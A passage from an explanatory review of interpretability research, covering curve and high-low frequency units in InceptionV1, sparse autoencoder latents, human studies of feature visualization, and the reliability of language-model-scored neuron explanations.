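*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) addresses the worry that these methods work only on features people would have guessed. It describes fifteen units in mixed3a, the layer before the curve units, that the researchers had not expected to find. Each responds to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other, such as a hummingbird's feathers against a blurred background. They also respond when the level of detail changes within a single object, so they are not simply boundary detectors. Using drawn patterns, the researchers found that each unit responds best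 to a limited range of orientations and that together the units cover the full circle.

The weights showed that the units get their orientation mostly from placing unoriented earlier units side by side, rather than from combining units that were already oriented. In every case the strongest weights came from the same two groups of earlier units, one for fine textures and one for coarse ones, and only the arrangement differed. The researchers then split the weights mathematically into two components and tested each with drawn textures. One responded to fine textures and the other to coarse ones, mostly regardless of orientation. Of the twenty units in the next layer most strongly connected to the fifteen, eight help to detect boundaries.

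The researchers found similar units in three other networks, at about the same relative depth. Curve units also appear in more than one network. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a curve circuit in a vision transformer, a type of image network built from the same kinds of layers as a language model. Color-contrast features feed into a line detector, and line detectors feed into curve detectors, much as in InceptionV1. This is only one circuit, and the paper's researchers already knew what the curve circuit in InceptionV1 looked like.

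These are all early features, for which test images are easy to draw. The same tests take much more work for later features. To test a unit for dog heads, Olah and colleagues suggested rendering a 3D model of a dog's head from different angles. Interventions can be easier on later features. In his talk, Olah reported that removing a unit for right-facing heads and necks made the network misclassify animals facing right.

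Olah also estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", including about 80% of those in the early layers. That must be a looser standard than the one used for the curve units, since studying ten of them took months.

### Single features in language models

The nearest counterpart in language is a set of case studies in *Towards Monosemanticity*. Bricken and colleagues examined four latents from a one-layer transformer in detail, for Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64, a way of encoding data as text. People can easily verify these properties, which makes up for the lack of anything like a drawn curve. For Arabic, Bricken and colleagues gave each token a score:

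$$s=\log\frac{P(\text{token}\mid\text{Arabic script})}{P(\text{token})}$$

The score is high for tokens that are much more common in Arabic script than in text generally. The researchers could use it to test both specificity (Arabic is present when the latent is active) and sensitivity (the latent is active when Arabic is present). Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. The correlation between the latent's activation and the score was 0.74, which is good but well short of perfect. The language study was stricter here than the curve study, which had no comparable figure for sensitivity.

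They tested the latent's downstream effect by setting it to zero and by forcing it to a high value. The high value made the model write Arabic. Rabiza notes that they also had a person rate the interpretability of latents and neurons without knowing which was which, and the latents scored much higher.

However, these case studies lack the most demanding of the seven arguments, because nobody rebuilt the Arabic latent by hand. Their subjects were arguably even easier than curves, since a list of characters is enough to define a script.

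These checks became harder to apply as dictionaries grew. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. No list of tokens defines the Golden Gate Bridge or a bug in code, so they could not reuse the score from the Arabic study. For a few latents, they had Claude 3 Opus rate from 0 to 3 how well the text that activated the latent matched its proposed meaning. These ratings test specificity but not sensitivity, which would require collecting passages about the bridge independently and counting how many the latent missed.

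Templeton and colleagues also tested the effect on behavior. When they held the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its maximum activation, Claude described itself as the bridge. This is strong evidence that the latent can influence the output, but weaker evidence about what it does at its normal strength.

Researchers could not study individual features carefully enough to keep up with the growing number of latents. The ten curve units were about a thousandth of InceptionV1's neurons, and Bricken and colleagues' four latents were about a thousandth of their 4,096. Studying the same share of 34 million latents would require 34,000 case studies. For most latents, researchers turned to automated scoring, which a later section covers.

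Some researchers still study a few language features closely. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Gurnee and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in fixed-width text. The model must track how many characters the current line contains, although it receives tokens, not characters. They found a family of features that each respond to a limited range of character counts, much as each curve unit responds to a range of angles. Researchers can also vary the character count at will and check it exactly. The team then traced how attention heads compare the count with the line width, and tested their account by intervening on the model's activations. The study has much of the thoroughness of the curve study, but it depended on finding a behavior governed by an easily measured number.

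### The missing curve detectors

The curve units later provided a test for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). When Cammarata's team plotted the responses of the ten units around a circle, they found two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom, where no ordinary curve unit responded strongly. "Double curve" units, which respond to two very different orientations, helped fill these gaps. If InceptionV1 represents the missing orientations across several units, an SAE should find latents for them.

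Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on five early layers and tested the latents on the kind of drawn curves Cammarata's team had used. Some latents closely matched known curve units, and others responded to orientations in several of the gaps those units left.

Usually a researcher trains an SAE, looks at what activates a latent and then labels it. Here the gaps had already been public for four years, and nothing in the SAE's training loss refers to curves or angles. The latents could easily have clustered around the orientations that already had units, or responded to drawn curves in no clear pattern. The drawings also gave an exact measure of orientation, so no one had to judge it from photographs.

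Gorton examined one double-curve unit more closely. It split mainly into three latents, two that each responded to one orientation and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with stronger sparsity penalties. As the penalty increased, the maximum activation of the third latent fell and those of the other two rose. This supports the suspicion but doesn't prove it, because a stronger penalty affects every latent.

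Gorton drew photographs from ten ranges of activation, not just the top one. Gorton also found that Lucent, a feature visualization library, had introduced small errors when converting InceptionV1 to another software framework. These errors changed the network's behavior significantly, so Gorton corrected them to study the same network as the original researchers.

The paper is only four pages of results and examples, and Gorton calls it a very early report that does not try to establish a general trend. It shows a subset of the new curve latents and does not compare them with latents from a random dictionary. Gorton also knew about the gaps in advance and could look for latents that filled them.

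*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-authored, argues that InceptionV1 represents the orientation of a curve as a single continuous loop in activation space, with each unit or latent responding to one section of the loop. On this view, a dictionary fills the gaps because it divides the loop more finely, and the new latents need not correspond to separate features in the network.

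Fel and colleagues used what they call a block-sparse featurizer. It resembles an SAE, but it switches whole groups of directions on and off together. The overall strength of a group indicates whether a curve is present, and the balance among its directions indicates the curve's orientation. One group of 16 directions stayed active for drawn curves at every orientation. As the orientation $\theta$ goes through a full turn, the group's contribution $m(\theta)$ to the activations returns to where it started, so one can write it as a sum of waves:

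$$m(\theta)=c+\sum_{\omega\ge 1}\big(a_\omega\cos\omega\theta+b_\omega\sin\omega\theta\big)$$

Here $c$, $a_\omega$ and $b_\omega$ are fixed vectors, and $\omega$ is the number of times a wave repeats in one turn. The waves with $\omega$ = 1, 2 and 3 accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The wave with $\omega$ = 2 repeats every 180 degrees. Fel and colleagues use this to explain an older observation that the responses of some curve units also repeat every 180 degrees instead of every 360.

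Fel and colleagues report that only three waves explain 89% of the variance, and that this is far from what a random baseline gives. This result is informative, but the formula's fit alone is no evidence for their account, because a sum of waves can fit any smooth loop.

The researchers chose curves because they thought they already knew how the network represents them. But they know for certain only the orientation of each curve they draw. Whether the network represents those orientations with many separate features or with one loop is still a matter of interpretation, and Gorton's latents are compatible with both.

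## Experiments with human participants

The researchers who studied curve units mostly relied on their own judgment of what a picture showed. From 2020, a group centered on the University of Tübingen tested whether such pictures help other people, using methods from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures how people respond to controlled stimuli. They reasoned that if a picture explains a unit, someone who has seen it should be able to predict how the unit responds to a new image. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim had described this kind of test, called forward simulation, in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017).

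### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) describes the first such experiments on units inside a network. Participants saw two sets of reference images for a unit of InceptionV1, typically nine that activated it strongly and nine that activated it least. They also saw two new photographs, one from each extreme, and had to pick the one that activated the unit strongly. Chance accuracy was 50%.

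In Borowski and colleagues' first experiment, ten people chose correctly 82% of the time with feature visualizations as references, 92% with photographs, and close to chance with no references. The researchers had included the photographs only as a baseline, but participants were also more confident with them and, on correct trials, answered about 3.7 seconds faster. A second experiment with 23 people gave the same result, and participants with experience of convolutional networks did no better than those without it. Units that the researchers had picked for their clear visualizations were not significantly easier than randomly chosen ones.

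Photographs had an advantage in this task because the new images were photographs too. If a unit responds to beaks, the photographs that activate it most will also show feathers and sky, and so will the one the participant has to find. Feature visualization is supposed to remove these coincidental details, even though they help participants pick the right image in this task.

### Covering part of a photograph

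The group's next experiment removed this advantage. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. One copy had the square where it lowered the activation most, and the other had it where it lowered the activation least. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the unit more. Both copies had the same background, so the answer depended on knowing which part of the picture the unit responds to.

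The study involved 323 crowd workers, with 50 in each of the main experiment's five conditions. Two authors also took the test as experts. The crowd workers scored 67% with feature visualizations and 66% to 67% with photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. They scored 60% with no references, presumably because a square covering the main object usually matters more than one covering the sky.

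All four kinds of reference therefore added only about seven points. With margins of error of three to five points, visualizations could still have a small advantage, but they should have had a clear advantage on this task.

### Nine models and harder questions

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the task with two photographs again to test whether newer networks are easier to understand. They thought larger models might be, since the need for superposition falls as a network gets more units. Their nine models ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and some had been trained on 400 million images instead of about 1 million.

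More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed the quality checks. For each model and type of reference image, the researchers recruited people until 63 had passed the checks. Each person answered 40 real questions, enough for 30 answers on each of 84 units. No newer model was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. People scored about 80% on every model when the reference images were photographs, and they did worse with visualizations on every model tested with them.

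For two of the models, the researchers then made the questions slightly harder. They kept the same references but drew the new photographs from the 99th and 1st percentiles of activations instead of the very extremes. Accuracy with photographs fell sharply, and accuracy with visualizations fell almost to 50%. The 80% figure therefore applies only to a unit's most extreme responses.

A unit's strongest activations might come from different content than its moderately strong ones, which would make the harder questions unfair. The researchers checked 15 units and found that activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top. This only partly answers the objection, because a unit that responds strongly to cats and a little less to cars could produce the same smooth curve.

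The experiment cost about $12,000, and the researchers estimated that testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. They released their data so that others could develop automatic substitutes. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) introduced one, an image-similarity measure that predicted people's choices reasonably well, but only for early layers.

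### Networks built to fool feature visualization

The experiments above measure what people learn from a visualization, but a visualization can also misrepresent the unit itself. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, altered networks so that their visualizations changed while their behavior stayed almost the same. In InceptionV1's last layer, they took a unit $F$ that responds to feathers and a unit $D$ that responds to donuts. They added a small classifier $E$ that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for the kind of image that appears during feature visualization. They then wired up a new unit $A$, which in effect computes

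$$A=\mathrm{ReLU}(D-kE)+\mathrm{ReLU}\big(F-k(1-E)\big)$$

where $k$ is a very large number. For a photograph, $E$ is 1, so the first term is zero and $A$ equals $F$. During feature visualization, $E$ is 0, so the second term is zero and $A$ equals $D$. The unit responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualization shows a donut.

Geirhos and colleagues did this to every unit in the last layer, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They also changed the circuit slightly to make a visualization show the Mona Lisa. Their second method needed no classifier. Feature visualizations usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does, so the researchers added a component that switches on only at those levels. This made all 512 visualizations in one layer of another network, ResNet-50, nearly identical without changing its accuracy.

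Someone has to build such a network on purpose, so the result matters most to outside auditors, who can't rely on visualizations of a model they didn't train.

To find out whether ordinary networks have a similar problem, Geirhos and colleagues compared how an unaltered InceptionV1 processes photographs and visualizations. They used visualizations of units in the last layer, each of which stands for a known class. At each layer, they measured how closely the activations for a visualization of the cat unit, for example, matched those for photographs of cats. On their scale, two photographs of the same class score 1 and two of different classes score 0. Visualizations scored around 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, where a visualization of the cat unit matched photographs of cats about as poorly as a photograph of a pizza would. The scores rose in the last third.

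Some of this gap may be due to style, since all photographs have realistic lighting and texture, which synthetic images lack. Geirhos and colleagues accept that low-level features may differ, but argue that the middle layers, which supposedly detect parts of objects, should still respond alike to both. Their test covered one visualization method and the last layer of one network, so it is weak evidence about the curve units, which are only a few layers from the input.

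### What the impossibility result assumes

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what feature visualization can guarantee. They treat a unit as a function $f$ that gives each possible image a number between 0 and 1. A viewer learns only the images with the highest and lowest values, and those two values, then uses some rule $D$ to predict the unit's response to other images.

One rule always works to some extent. If the viewer predicts the midpoint between the two values every time, the error is never more than half the range. The theorem shows that no rule can promise anything better. For any unit $f$, there is another unit $f'$ with the same visualization for which

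$$\max_{x}\,\lvert f'(x)-D(x)\rvert \;\ge\; \frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}$$

This remains true if the viewer knows that the unit belongs to a neural network, or that the function only increases. For example, on inputs between 0 and 1, the functions $x$ and $x^{10}$ are both lowest at 0 and highest at 1, so they have the same "visualization". But at 0.8 the first gives 0.8 and the second about 0.11, so the viewer can't even tell whether the response is closer to its minimum or its maximum.

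The proof assumes that the viewer sees only the two extremes, whereas researchers usually look at several visualizations together with photographs. It also requires the guarantee to hold for every function and every image, including pure noise. A method can fail this strict standard and still be right most of the time about photographs, so the theorem doesn't contradict the 82% that Borowski and colleagues measured. But it means that confidence in a visualization has to come from experiments or from other knowledge about the network.

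### What remains of the causal claim

These studies largely accept that things appear in a visualization because they raised the unit's activation. They undermine the further conclusion that the same things activate the unit in photographs. In the altered network, the donut in the visualization activates unit $A$, but a photograph of a donut does not.

*Zoom In* used feature visualization as its first argument that curves cause the curve units to respond. Researchers also tested those units with curves they drew themselves, which changes the input just as directly, and traced the response through the weights, so the case for the units doesn't depend on feature visualization. Few later units have been studied as closely, and for the rest a visualization is better treated as a source of hypotheses. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to explore, not to confirm, and always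 alongside photographs. They add that someone with access to the network can manipulate which photographs activate a unit, too.

### Right answers without understanding

People can score above chance on the two-photograph task without useful references, a flaw that Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) demonstrated in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They reused trials from the 2023 study but replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These images give almost no information about what activates the unit, so people should have scored 50%, but 62 people scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 over 2,480 trials, and 46 people scored 53.6% on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, over 1,840 trials.

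Colin and colleagues attribute this to a process of elimination. Participants could still see the references that activate the unit least. If those all showed corn, for example, a participant could reject the new photograph with corn in it without knowing what the unit detects.

The 2023 study had scored ResNet-50 above ViT-B/32, by 83% to 80%. Colin and colleagues subtracted each model's new baseline, which reversed the order. But subtraction favors the model with the lower baseline, because that model has more room to improve. The alternative is to divide by the room available. If people understand a share $u$ of the trials and score at the baseline $b$ on the rest, their total score is $u+(1-u)b$, and so

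$$u=\frac{\text{score}-b}{1-b}$$

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Published score | 83% | 80% |
| Score with uninformative references | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference | 23.0 points | 26.4 points |
| Share of trials understood, $u$ | 57.5% | 56.9% |

By this measure the two models are practically tied, so the reversal depends on the choice of correction. The 3.4-point lead after subtraction is also only slightly larger than the two baselines' combined margin of error of about 3 points. The original ranking was weak as well, because Zimmermann and colleagues had decided when planning their experiment that a difference of less than 10 points would have no practical importance.

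The control experiment weakens the claim that people score far above chance, since the proper baseline for these two models is 60% or 54% rather than 50%. It has less effect on the finding that photographs help more than visualizations. In one condition, Borowski and colleagues showed a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, so participants could not answer by elimination. They still scored 73% with a photograph and 65% with a visualization.

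### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two tasks that participants cannot solve by eliminating a wrong option. They tested latents from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead of single units, because single units can be polysemantic. They ran the same 559 images through each of six vision transformers and selected the three latents that contributed most to the model's prediction for each image. Participants saw a feature visualization of a latent, nine photographs that strongly activate it, and heatmaps showing where it is active in each photograph.

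In the pointing task, participants clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the latent to be active. The score depends on $p$, the share of the photograph's pixels with a lower heatmap value than the clicked one, and on $p_\mu$, the same share for the heatmap's average value:

$$s=\begin{cases}0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p<p_\mu\\[2ex] 0.5+0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

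If the average value is at the 80th percentile, a click at the 95th percentile scores 0.875 and one at the 40th scores 0.25. Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but clicks spread evenly over this photograph would average 0.35. The chance level is lower for latents active in a small area, so the scale scores them slightly too low.

In the describing task, participants wrote a short description of the latent and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, measured how well each description fit the photographs (plausibility). A language model measured how similar different people's descriptions were (agreement).

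About 440 people took part, and the analysis covers roughly 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed the checks. Two of the models were trained on labeled images. The other four are foundation models, trained on broad data for use in many tasks. All are about the same size except ViT-S, which is smaller.

| Model | Training | Pointing (out of 100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
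| ViT-S | Labeled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labeled images | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Foundation | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Foundation | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Foundation | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Foundation | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

Every foundation model scored below ViT-B on pointing, plausibility and agreement. The plausibility gaps are small in absolute terms, but the range of scores is also narrow, from about 0.19 for mismatched descriptions to about 0.35 for the highest scores. The pointing gap is easier to interpret, and the models ranked in broadly the same order when the researchers rescored the clicks with a different kind of heatmap.

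Models whose latents are active in small, well-defined areas did best. This property had a correlation of 0.91 with pointing and 0.99 with plausibility. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, did much better on pointing than DINOv2.

Colin and colleagues also conclude that interpretability is unrelated to model performance. This is less certain, because with only six models even a strong correlation can be statistically insignificant. The correlation between plausibility and performance on segmentation, the task of dividing a picture into labeled regions, was −0.77 (p = 0.07). The comparison may also favor the models trained on labels, since the researchers used ImageNet both to train the SAEs and to choose the latents.

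Participants were most confident about DINOv2, yet it ranked last on pointing and agreement and second to last on plausibility. This gives other studies reason to be cautious about relying on confidence ratings.

### Human studies of language-model features

Human tests of this kind are older for text than for image units. In 2009, researchers tested topic models, programs that sort words into themes, by asking people to spot a word that didn't belong. Researchers who study language-model features still use human judges, but less often and on a much smaller scale. Most studies now ask people whether a feature seems interpretable, a question with no right answer, instead of asking them to predict what the feature will do.

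In 2022, Anthropic used blinded ratings to test SoLU, an activation function designed to make neurons less polysemantic. According to a forum summary, *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, the test had three evaluators and should be repeated with more. The blinded comparison in *Towards Monosemanticity* had one evaluator.

The best-designed rating study is in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). Five people rated 150 latents from one language model and seven rated 192 from another, without knowing which type of SAE each latent came from. They judged whether each latent was interpretable, and their answers were scored 2 for "Yes", 1 for "Maybe" and 0 for "No". Gated SAEs averaged 0.13 higher than the baseline, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26, and the researchers concluded only that the two types were comparable. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) reports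 a similar blinded study, in which five raters scored three types of SAE as about equally interpretable.

Other studies had weaker safeguards. For *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two authors inspected 30 latents per SAE together. They acknowledge that they may have been overconfident about some latents and missed the meaning of others.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) is unusual in using crowd workers, who rated the interpretability of neurons and latents from 0 to 100. Random neurons averaged 32.6 and random latents 52.8, while latents from two circuits the researchers had found averaged 62.3 and 81.5. The workers often described a latent by topic, such as politics, and overlooked grammatical patterns, such as plural nouns. This problem has no obvious equivalent in image studies with lay participants.

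All these ratings measure whether people think they understand a feature. As the DINOv2 result shows, they can be confident and wrong.

In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used a task with right answers, adapting it from the 2009 test and relating it to the experiments on image units. The task is to pick the intruder from five short texts, four of which activate a latent. A guess is right 20% of the time. They took the test themselves on 56 latents and scored 65%, rising to 78% for texts that activated the latent most strongly. Accuracy fell with weaker activations but stayed well above chance. The result is not directly comparable to the vision study, where accuracy collapsed on harder questions, because the tasks differ. Paulo and Belrose drew all four activating texts from the same range of activation, whereas participants in the vision study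 had to judge moderate activations from extreme examples.

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest match to the two-photograph task. Three annotators read an explanation of a latent and chose which of two texts with similar content activates it. Over 50 latents, guessing would give 25 right answers on average. The annotators averaged 31 with explanations from Neuronpedia, a public database of latents, and 43.67 with explanations from the paper's own method. The researchers hid which method had produced each explanation. These scores measure how well the explanations work, which is not quite the same as how interpretable the latents are, since a bad explanation can make a clear latent look obscure.

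In several recent studies, a language model does the scoring and people only check its work. For *C²R* (2026), three annotators judged 30 latents to confirm that a model's scores agreed with theirs, and *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes a similar check. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, relies on an earlier paper's finding that model and human judgments correlate.

The rating format has also spread to vision. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, 16 students without specialist knowledge rated SAE latents using the same "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" options. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, four people and two AI models rated visualizations of 100 latents.

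Large experiments are probably rare partly because they are expensive. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues call existing crowdsourced evaluations noisy and expensive, and point out that they typically test only the inputs that activate a feature most. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated a cost of about $3.60 per unit for InceptionV1. At that rate, testing all 34 million latents in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet would cost about $120 million.

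## Explanations scored by language models

Nick Cammarata, who had spent months studying ten curve units, later helped to automate this kind of work. He proposed having GPT-4, then OpenAI's best language model, explain the neurons of a smaller model. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a procedure that also scores each explanation, and ran it on all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. Most automated interpretability scores for SAE latents derive from their method.

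### Explaining, simulating and comparing

The procedure needs a model to study and two helpers, an explainer and a simulator. GPT-4 served as both. Researchers first run many short excerpts of text through the model under study, record the neuron's activation on every token, and rescale the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10. The explainer receives the excerpts that activate the neuron most strongly, with the activation beside each token, and writes a short explanation such as "days of the week". The simulator receives only this explanation and some other excerpts, and predicts the activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the true activations $a_t$ and the predicted ones $\hat a_t$:

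$$r=\frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

Suppose the excerpt is "We met on Friday morning" and each word is one token.

| | We | met | on | Friday | morning | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 5 | |
| Predicted from "days of the week" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Predicted from "days of the week and times of day" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0.99 |

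For the first explanation, the true activations average 3 and the predictions average 2. The products of the paired deviations from these averages add up to 60, and the squared deviations add up to 62 and 80. The score is therefore 60/√(62 × 80), or 0.85. Halving every prediction would leave the score unchanged, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

The score covers all the tokens in ten excerpts, usually five that activate the neuron strongly and five random ones. Neurons activate so rarely that random excerpts alone would give the simulator little to predict.

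A correlation doesn't measure whether the neuron affects the model's output. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes a second score that does. Bills and colleagues replaced the neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. The score is 1 if they don't change, and 0 if they change as much as they do when every activation is replaced with the neuron's average. This score takes a lot of computation, so the team mostly relied on the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. They also checked that people preferred the higher-scoring explanations, in case GPT-4 was writing explanations that only GPT-4 could use.

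Most of the explanations scored poorly. *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, OpenAI's shorter post with the same title as the paper, reports that over 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, but that most of these neurons were not very interesting. Neurons in layer 10 averaged 0.147. When the researchers searched that layer for directions that GPT-4 could explain well, the average rose to 0.718. This fits the idea that single neurons are the wrong thing to explain, although the search optimized the score itself.

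Even low scores were useful. Because every neuron had a score, researchers could compare layers and models without relying on hand-picked examples, and they found that scores fell in later layers and larger models. SAE developers soon began comparing dictionaries the same way.

### From predicted strengths to yes-or-no answers

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) changed the simulator's task. An SAE latent is inactive on nearly all text, so they considered it more important to predict whether the latent is active than how strongly. They treated an explanation as a classifier that separates text that activates the latent from text that doesn't.

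In the detection task, a language model uses the explanation to predict which of several passages activate the latent. In the fuzzing task, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model classifies whether they fit the explanation. An explanation that identifies the right words but the wrong contexts can score well on fuzzing but worse on detection, so the two scores are more informative together.

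Both tasks need much less output than a prediction for every token. EleutherAI, the research group behind the method, estimated that explaining 1.5 million latents of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with an open model and about $200,000 with earlier methods. The lower figure is less than a tenth of a cent per latent, far below the cost of testing human participants. Researchers can also use the savings to test weaker activations, which the original score mostly left out.

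Some latents are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found one in Google's open model Gemma 2 9B that made the model write words related to reputation, although no simple description covered the texts that activated it. For such cases they proposed intervention scoring, which measures how much more easily another model can guess the explanation after reading text written under the latent's influence. Detection became more common than intervention scoring, and SAEBench, the benchmark for SAEs, uses a version of detection.

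### Top examples can mislead

Two years before researchers first used GPT-4 to explain neurons, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce et al., 2021) showed that the sentences that most strongly activate a neuron can suggest a clear but wrong explanation if they all come from one source. For neuron 221 in BERT's last layer, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia were about historical events and often began with a date, and those from a collection of novels described people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

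The researchers then judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top examples or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets for neurons, 27 of 33 sets for random directions, and 4 of 29 sets of random sentences. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction share a theme. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the theme changes with the dataset. The result is less favorable to neurons than the one from InceptionV1, where random directions looked interpretable less often than single units did. But the main experiment covered only the last layer of one model, and the researchers checked two earlier layers informally.

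If the explainer's excerpts and the simulator's come from the same source, a high score does not show that the explanation holds for other text. An explanation that holds only for Quora questions will still predict activations on other Quora questions very well.

### Precision, recall and causal effect

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the GPT-2 XL explanations that had scored at least 0.8. For each one, they had a language model list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and write a sentence using each. They also searched a large body of text for other inputs that activated the neuron. On average, the neurons activated on 64% of the inputs that fit their explanations (precision), and 50% of the inputs that activated the neurons fit the explanations (recall). One neuron with the explanation "days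 of the week" did not activate on a sentence about Thursday but did activate on one about the Declaration of Independence.

Explanations with such errors can still score highly because the score depends on so few excerpts. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". The mistake shows only if "2001" appears in the random excerpts. If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance that at least one of five does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the wrong explanation would almost always get a perfect score.

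The test is strict because it counts any activation above zero. OpenAI had claimed only that, according to GPT-4, these explanations accounted for most of a neuron's strongest activations. Still, a reader who sees the explanation "days of the week" with a score of 0.8 will expect the neuron to respond to "Thursday".

The explanations did worse on causal tests. GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is" correctly. If a neuron carries the year, patching in its activation from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. Huang and colleagues designed tasks like this for numbers, verbs, times and places, and patched the neurons with the highest-scoring explanations for each concept. On most tasks this had about as much effect as patching random neurons. Patching neurons whose activations closely tracked the relevant tokens had a much larger effect, so some neurons did have a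 causal role, but selecting neurons by explanation score failed to find them.

Part of the failure may come from the neurons rather than the explanations, because the researchers found no task in which patching a single neuron changed the model's answer. OpenAI had acknowledged that its method ignored a neuron's effects on the output. For example, a neuron that activates on periods might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences.

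Huang and colleagues also doubted that ordinary language is precise enough for these explanations. More than 30% of the explanations contained the phrase "related to". An explanation such as "pizza and related food items" could cover all Italian food or only pizza toppings, and this vagueness makes it hard to prove wrong.

### How stable the scores are

SAE developers use these scores to argue that one dictionary is better than another. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) examined how much the score of the same SAE changes when the test changes. Using SAEs for two language models, they varied the source of the text, the random choice of examples, the explainer and the wording of the explanation.

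They measured stability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents. It is 1 if each latent gets the same score every time, and close to 0 if the differences are mostly noise. When they drew new examples, the correlation was 0.18 and 0.07 for detection on the two models and about zero for simulation. The ten best latents in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another barely more than they would by chance. When they reworded the explanations, detection stayed stable, with correlations of 0.82 and 0.93, but the correlations for fuzzing were only 0.24 and 0.27, which suggests that fuzzing scores depend on wording as well as meaning.

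An average over many latents is much steadier, because errors in individual scores largely cancel out. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran SAEBench's automated score five times on the same SAE and got a mean of 0.839 and a standard deviation of 0.004. But Chanin also found that the score could not reliably separate four SAEs of the same design that differed in one setting, which is the kind of comparison developers often make. The automated score can therefore detect large differences between dictionaries, but it's a poor way to pick out individual latents for further study.

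A language model might also get the right answers without using the explanation. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, the public database of latents. The software marked an average of 3.6 tokens in the inactive examples and 1.9 in the active ones. A simple rule sorted the examples by counting marks, given the number of marks in the test's inactive examples. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on active and inactive examples) was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the explanations.

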